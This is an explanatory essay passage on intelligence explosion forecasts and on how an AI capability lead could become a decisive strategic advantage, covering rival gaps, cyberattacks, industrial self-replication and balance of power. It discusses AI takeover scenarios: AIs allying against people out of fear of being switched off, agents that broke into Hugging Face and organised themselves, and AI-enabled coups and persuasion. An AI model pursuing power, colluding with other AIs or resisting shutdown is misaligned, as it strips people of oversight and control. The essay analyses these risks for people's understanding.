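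One of his readers, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to choose what to measure. She thought most of the work was turning a vague aim such as "general intelligence" into a score that an AI can't exploit, and making the data that would raise that score through real improvement. Patel answered that pretraining loss is already such a measure. An AI can try thousands of changes to a training method and see which ones improve predictions of text not used in training. He also suggested measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

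He thinks improvements on one measure usually spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful in many other fields.

To answer the point about data, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in medicine or law, so an AI that could do their job might be able to improve data too.

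Patel's case is strongest for pretraining, and OpenAI's loss figures fit it well. The comparison with mathematics is less exact for research as a whole. A correct proof settles its question, but a better score is useful only if performance also improves elsewhere. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A proof checker also takes only seconds or minutes, while the final test of a new training method may be a run that lasts months.

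The companies' own results are mixed. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Patel would expect such gains where success is easy to measure. But OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks involving code that serves models, even though that code is also fairly easy to test for speed and errors. Checkable answers help AI learn, but a task inside a large working system can be hard for other reasons.

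### What to look for in 2027

The most informative result would be a further change in pace while compute, staff and spending grow no faster than before. Another year at twice the old pace would not settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it.

| What to measure | Result that would favour an explosion | Result that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | The pace rises to three or four times the old one | The pace stays near twice the old one or falls |
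| OpenAI's score on the Epoch index | It clearly speeds up again, as pretraining loss did | It keeps to the trend that began in 2024 |
| Tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | Their length reaches several hours | Their length stays well under an hour |
| Research that Claude does with full autonomy | The share rises well above zero | The share stays near zero while the share it leads keeps growing |
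| Spending for each unit of progress | It falls or stays level | It keeps rising |

OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks provide a rough standard for the third row. The agents' odds of success on these tasks nearly tripled between March and October. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the agents will complete about 71% of the tasks in May 2027 and 87% in December. Results well below that would support Naam's claim that AI performance improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

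Cotra's extrapolation is the easiest to test, because it implies that superintelligence will arrive before the end of 2027. If it doesn't, an explosion could still come later, but the acceleration of 2026 would look more like a one-time gain. A slowdown on the index would be harder to interpret. METR notes that Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the index's tests, so the scores could level off even if the models were improving faster than ever.

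## 2014 to 2026: how quickly capability becomes power

An AI that made its owner's research ten times as fast would not, by itself, give that owner a single extra soldier, factory or vote. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked what else one actor would need in order to rule everyone else, and called the answer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others combined. The actor could be a state, a company or an AI. To gain such an advantage, it would have to

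1. get ahead of everyone else in capability;
2. stay ahead while the gap grows large enough to matter;
3. turn the gap into force, money or influence before the others catch up, band together or strike first.

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the time separating competitors. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts ten years, a rival three months behind goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader.

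Whoever is ahead can also lose the lead without using it. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the bomb, but it had few of them at first and little desire for another world war. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be less hesitant than a human government to use its lead.

### How far ahead the leaders are

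The top AI companies' best models were close in capability in late 2026. In October, Google's best model scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models both scored 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level on that index, though Astra was three points behind on another (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

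Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimates their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. At that rate, Google's three-point deficit in October was equivalent to about six weeks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 have been two to six months behind at launch, so their developers have stayed competitive without catching up.

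The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October scored about as well as the leading closed models of March and April. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't establish that the gap widened after July. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that closed models made unusually large jumps in April, and that the open-weight models it tested had only matched closed models from before then.

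All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. A laboratory that reserves its best AI for its own research could be much further ahead than its products suggest. Index scores may also make trailing models look more capable than they are. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

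Copying a model doesn't copy the chips that run it, either. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With identical software, American companies together could run about seven times as many AI researchers as Chinese companies could. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues similarly that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power depends largely on how much AI it can run, as it depends on labour today.

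### How a three-month lag grows

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and both make one month of progress each month. On 1 January the leader's AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same point three months later. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, counted from where the leader stood on 1 January.

| Date | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
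| 1 January | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 February | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 1 March | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 1 April | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 July | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is now thirty months of progress at the old pace. The Google system that fell short of a gold medal at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad came slightly less than thirty months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the leader were moving at twice the old pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress since October 2025, a three-month lag would equal only six months of progress at the old pace. The gap stops growing in April only because the leader's pace stops rising.

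The example assumes the rival has to discover everything itself. If spies or departing staff let it copy whatever the leader knew two weeks earlier, the gap at the tenfold pace is only five months.

An argument about slower takeoffs also depended on how quickly innovations leak. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) opposed the view that a gradual takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with progress spread among many projects and coalitions forming against the leader. He imagined technology advancing 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then. A lead of three years at the lower speed, or about four months at the higher one, would equal thirty years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, and he thought leads of that size had been enough for some nations to dominate others. The leader could keep its lead by hoarding its innovations.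 But according to a summary of the essay, Kokotajlo accepted that the argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times as fast, because the lead would then shorten in proportion to the speedup. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and gave an improved version.

A company that keeps its best AI secret can't earn money by selling it, yet it needs a great deal of money for chips. Secrecy is easier for a government, or for a company whose investors believe it will soon need no customers.

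### Why adoption takes time

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case that capability becomes power slowly. They expect AI to change the world about as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the changes people and organisations make to use those products. AI can speed up invention enormously without much affecting the other two. Early factory owners gained little from electricity when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors.

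Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A bank can buy the most capable AI available and still not let it approve loans. On this view, society can decide how much power AI gets, and has good reason to grant it slowly where mistakes would do serious harm.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff supports part of this. The models had their own workspaces and about as much background information as a new employee. The best did well at coding and data analysis, but none reliably met the organisation's standards. They were weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best performers, also shared first place on the Epoch index.

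*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay from May 2026, argues that solving problems well takes practice on real problems, which come only from slow, laborious contact with the world. An AI that had done nothing but AI research inside a data centre might therefore be superb at research but poor at commanding an army. If this is right, an AI would struggle to become broadly capable in secret, because it would have to learn out in the world, where competitors can watch it. Thousands of copies could gather experience at the same time, but some lessons have to be learned in sequence. For example, an AI can't learn how an enemy responds to its second move before making the first.

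Physical work also limits the advantage of a lead in AI. Suppose a new missile takes one year to design, three years to prepare for production and one year to test. An AI that designs it in a day cuts the total from five years to four. A rival that gets the same AI three months later will have its missile three months later, no matter how far behind its software fell during those months.

These limits don't bind everyone equally. A hospital needs approval and a bank needs its customers' trust, but an army at war can accept more risk, and an attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for economic growth than for a deliberate bid for power.

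### Attacks that need no factories

A cyberattack is software, so an AI that can build one needs very little physical work to use it. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied fixes that had not yet reached Firefox's more than 200 million users and worked out what flaws they repaired.

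Breaking into a whole organisation is harder. AISI tests this on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An earlier version of the same model, GLM-5.2, stalled at around step 11, even though the simulation had no defenders.

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A cyberattack might shut down power stations, steal a rival's models or sabotage its data centres, which would also help preserve the lead. But cutting off a country's electricity would not be enough to govern it, because the victim would still have soldiers and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Every attack also gives defenders a chance to find and repair the flaw. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*,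 describes a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026 that strained emergency teams. He took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software.

Persuasion needs even less equipment. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to the strongest AI could use it to sway a few key decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, human spies and swindlers sometimes succeed, and an AI could study a minister's every speech and try again each day. A minister who could consult an equally good AI would be harder to persuade, so this route depends heavily on how far the strongest AI is ahead of the others.

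An AI's owner could avoid some of the building work by buying existing factories. But the sellers would have to agree, and an alarmed government could block the purchases or freeze the accounts.

Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. This might stop the leader, or it might start a war over a lead that would never have become decisive.

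### When machines build machines

Physical limits matter less if AI removes them. In a paper published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, technology would advance twenty times as fast as before. A three-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the earlier pace, but armies with equipment five years apart often fight on fairly equal terms.

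Ajeya Cotra considers a much larger gap in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She thinks the first country with human-level AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if a six-month lead in AI became a centuries-long lead in weapons. For six months to equal two centuries of progress at today's pace, weapons technology would have to advance 400 times as fast as it does now. At ten times today's pace, six months would equal five years. People who agree about AI itself may therefore disagree about whether one country could dominate the rest, only because they differ on how much faster weapons technology would advance.

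Designs still have to be manufactured before they become weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion would begin once machines could make more machines with hardly any human labour, so that industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself. The outcome depends on how long industry takes to double. Suppose one actor starts with 1% of the world's industry, all of it able to copy itself, while the other 99% grows by 3% a year. Suppose also that a rival begins the same process three months later, from the same size.

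| Time for the actor's industry to double | Time to outgrow the other 99% | Rival's size compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14.5 years | 92% |
| 1 year | 6.9 years | 84% |
| 6 months | 3.4 years | 71% |
| 1 month | 7 months | 13% |

In the first three rows, a three-month lead is worth very little because the rival is nearly as large, and everyone has years to notice the new mines, factories and power stations. In the last row, where industry doubles every month, the same lead leaves the rival with about an eighth of the leader's industry. Doubling that fast would require machines that copied themselves, and everything they ran on, far faster than people build factories today. A superintelligence might invent such machines, but it would probably need slower ones to build the first of them.

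Cotra's slow takeoff has to wait for automated chip production and factories, so people would see its effects in the physical world before AI could do all of science. They would still have only a few years to respond.

### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

If nobody pulls far ahead, an AI that tried to seize power would face others almost as capable, much as Paul Christiano expected in 2018. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam argues for encouraging such a balance by spreading AI's capabilities as widely as possible, and he calls concentrated power the greatest risk. Many people who work on AI safety would prefer fewer models, under tight control.

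A short lag between the best closed models and the open-weight ones supports Naam's case because it keeps any single AI from dominating, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before anyone can download something similar. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. A four-month lag can therefore be too short for defenders to prepare for hackers, yet still long enough for one AI to become dominant.

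A simple model shows when a balance of power between AIs might protect people. Suppose two AIs each hold 40% of the world's power, people hold the other 20%, and any side with more than half can defeat the rest. Neither AI can win alone, and if one attacks the other, people can save themselves by joining the one under attack. This would work even if people had only 2% and the AIs had 49% each. But if one AI had 60%, everyone else combined could not stop it. In this model, people's safety depends less on their own strength than on how evenly matched the AIs are.

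The two AIs might instead join forces and divide the people's 20%. People could make a better offer to either AI: help us defeat the other, and we will share its 40%. The outcome would depend on which parties trusted each other. The AIs might be able to check each other's intentions in ways that people could not, and both might fear being switched off. If so, they would more naturally ally with each other against people.

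The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are some evidence that AIs can organise themselves. During the summer, groups of agents argued, pressured one another and chose leaders, according to a September review by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026). These agents all came from one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether an OpenAI system would side with a Google one. But a world with a billion AI agents might contain only a handful of different models. If copies of the same model reliably cooperate, that world would have only a handful of independent parties.

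A balance of power also works better against conquest than against destruction. An AI with an equally strong opponent may decide that it can't win a war. But a person who wants to release a virus isn't trying to win anything, and another AI that can design a second virus doesn't protect anyone from the first. Defenders need vaccines, masks and clean air, all of which take physical work. Naam can fairly reply that broad access to AI would help defenders prepare, but they would still have to stop every attacker.

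### A few people in control

AIs that always obey their owners could still leave most people powerless. Chan and colleagues observe that the checks within and between governments and companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A court can't easily restrain a president whose lawyers, spies and analysts are far more capable than the court's staff.

People who want to seize a state also need helpers, who can refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a plot requires 200 officials and officers, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If obedient AIs replace 190 of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, because the plotters need to trust fewer people, even if they are no more popular or better armed. A coup like this could remove in an afternoon the human influence that gradual disempowerment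 would erode over decades.

Competition among many companies would not remove this danger, because each government might rely on just one of them. Open-weight models help in one respect, since nobody can cut citizens off from a model they have already downloaded. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments should require their own AI systems to follow the law, tell the public how those systems work, and make sure citizens have AI good enough to detect and contest abuses. If rules to slow AI down are badly written, a government could use them to hold back every company except the one it favours, creating the concentration of power the rules were supposed to prevent.

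### Smith's doubt about the whole debate

Several of these dangers don't require an intelligence explosion, which gives some support to a complaint by the economist Noah Smith. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion.

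Two weeks later, in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith called the use of AI to create biological weapons the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill as a side effect of spreading, he noted, but a person could use AI to design one to kill. That danger depends on how good AI is at biology and who can use it. It would be just as serious if AI research never sped up, so a government that waited for economists to settle the value of *r* could prepare for the wrong danger.

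The best reply to Smith is Cotra's essay, though she wrote it before his. She argues that disagreement about AI's dangers is mostly disagreement about how fast it will transform the physical world. She thinks slowing AI down would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

Her point applies to Smith's own example. Suppose AI is two years of progress away from helping an amateur make a deadly virus, and governments need one year to stockpile masks and air filters. At the present pace, they finish a year early. If progress becomes ten times as fast, AI reaches that point in about ten weeks and the stockpile is almost ten months late. Governments would be better off starting today in both cases, so they don't need to settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion first.
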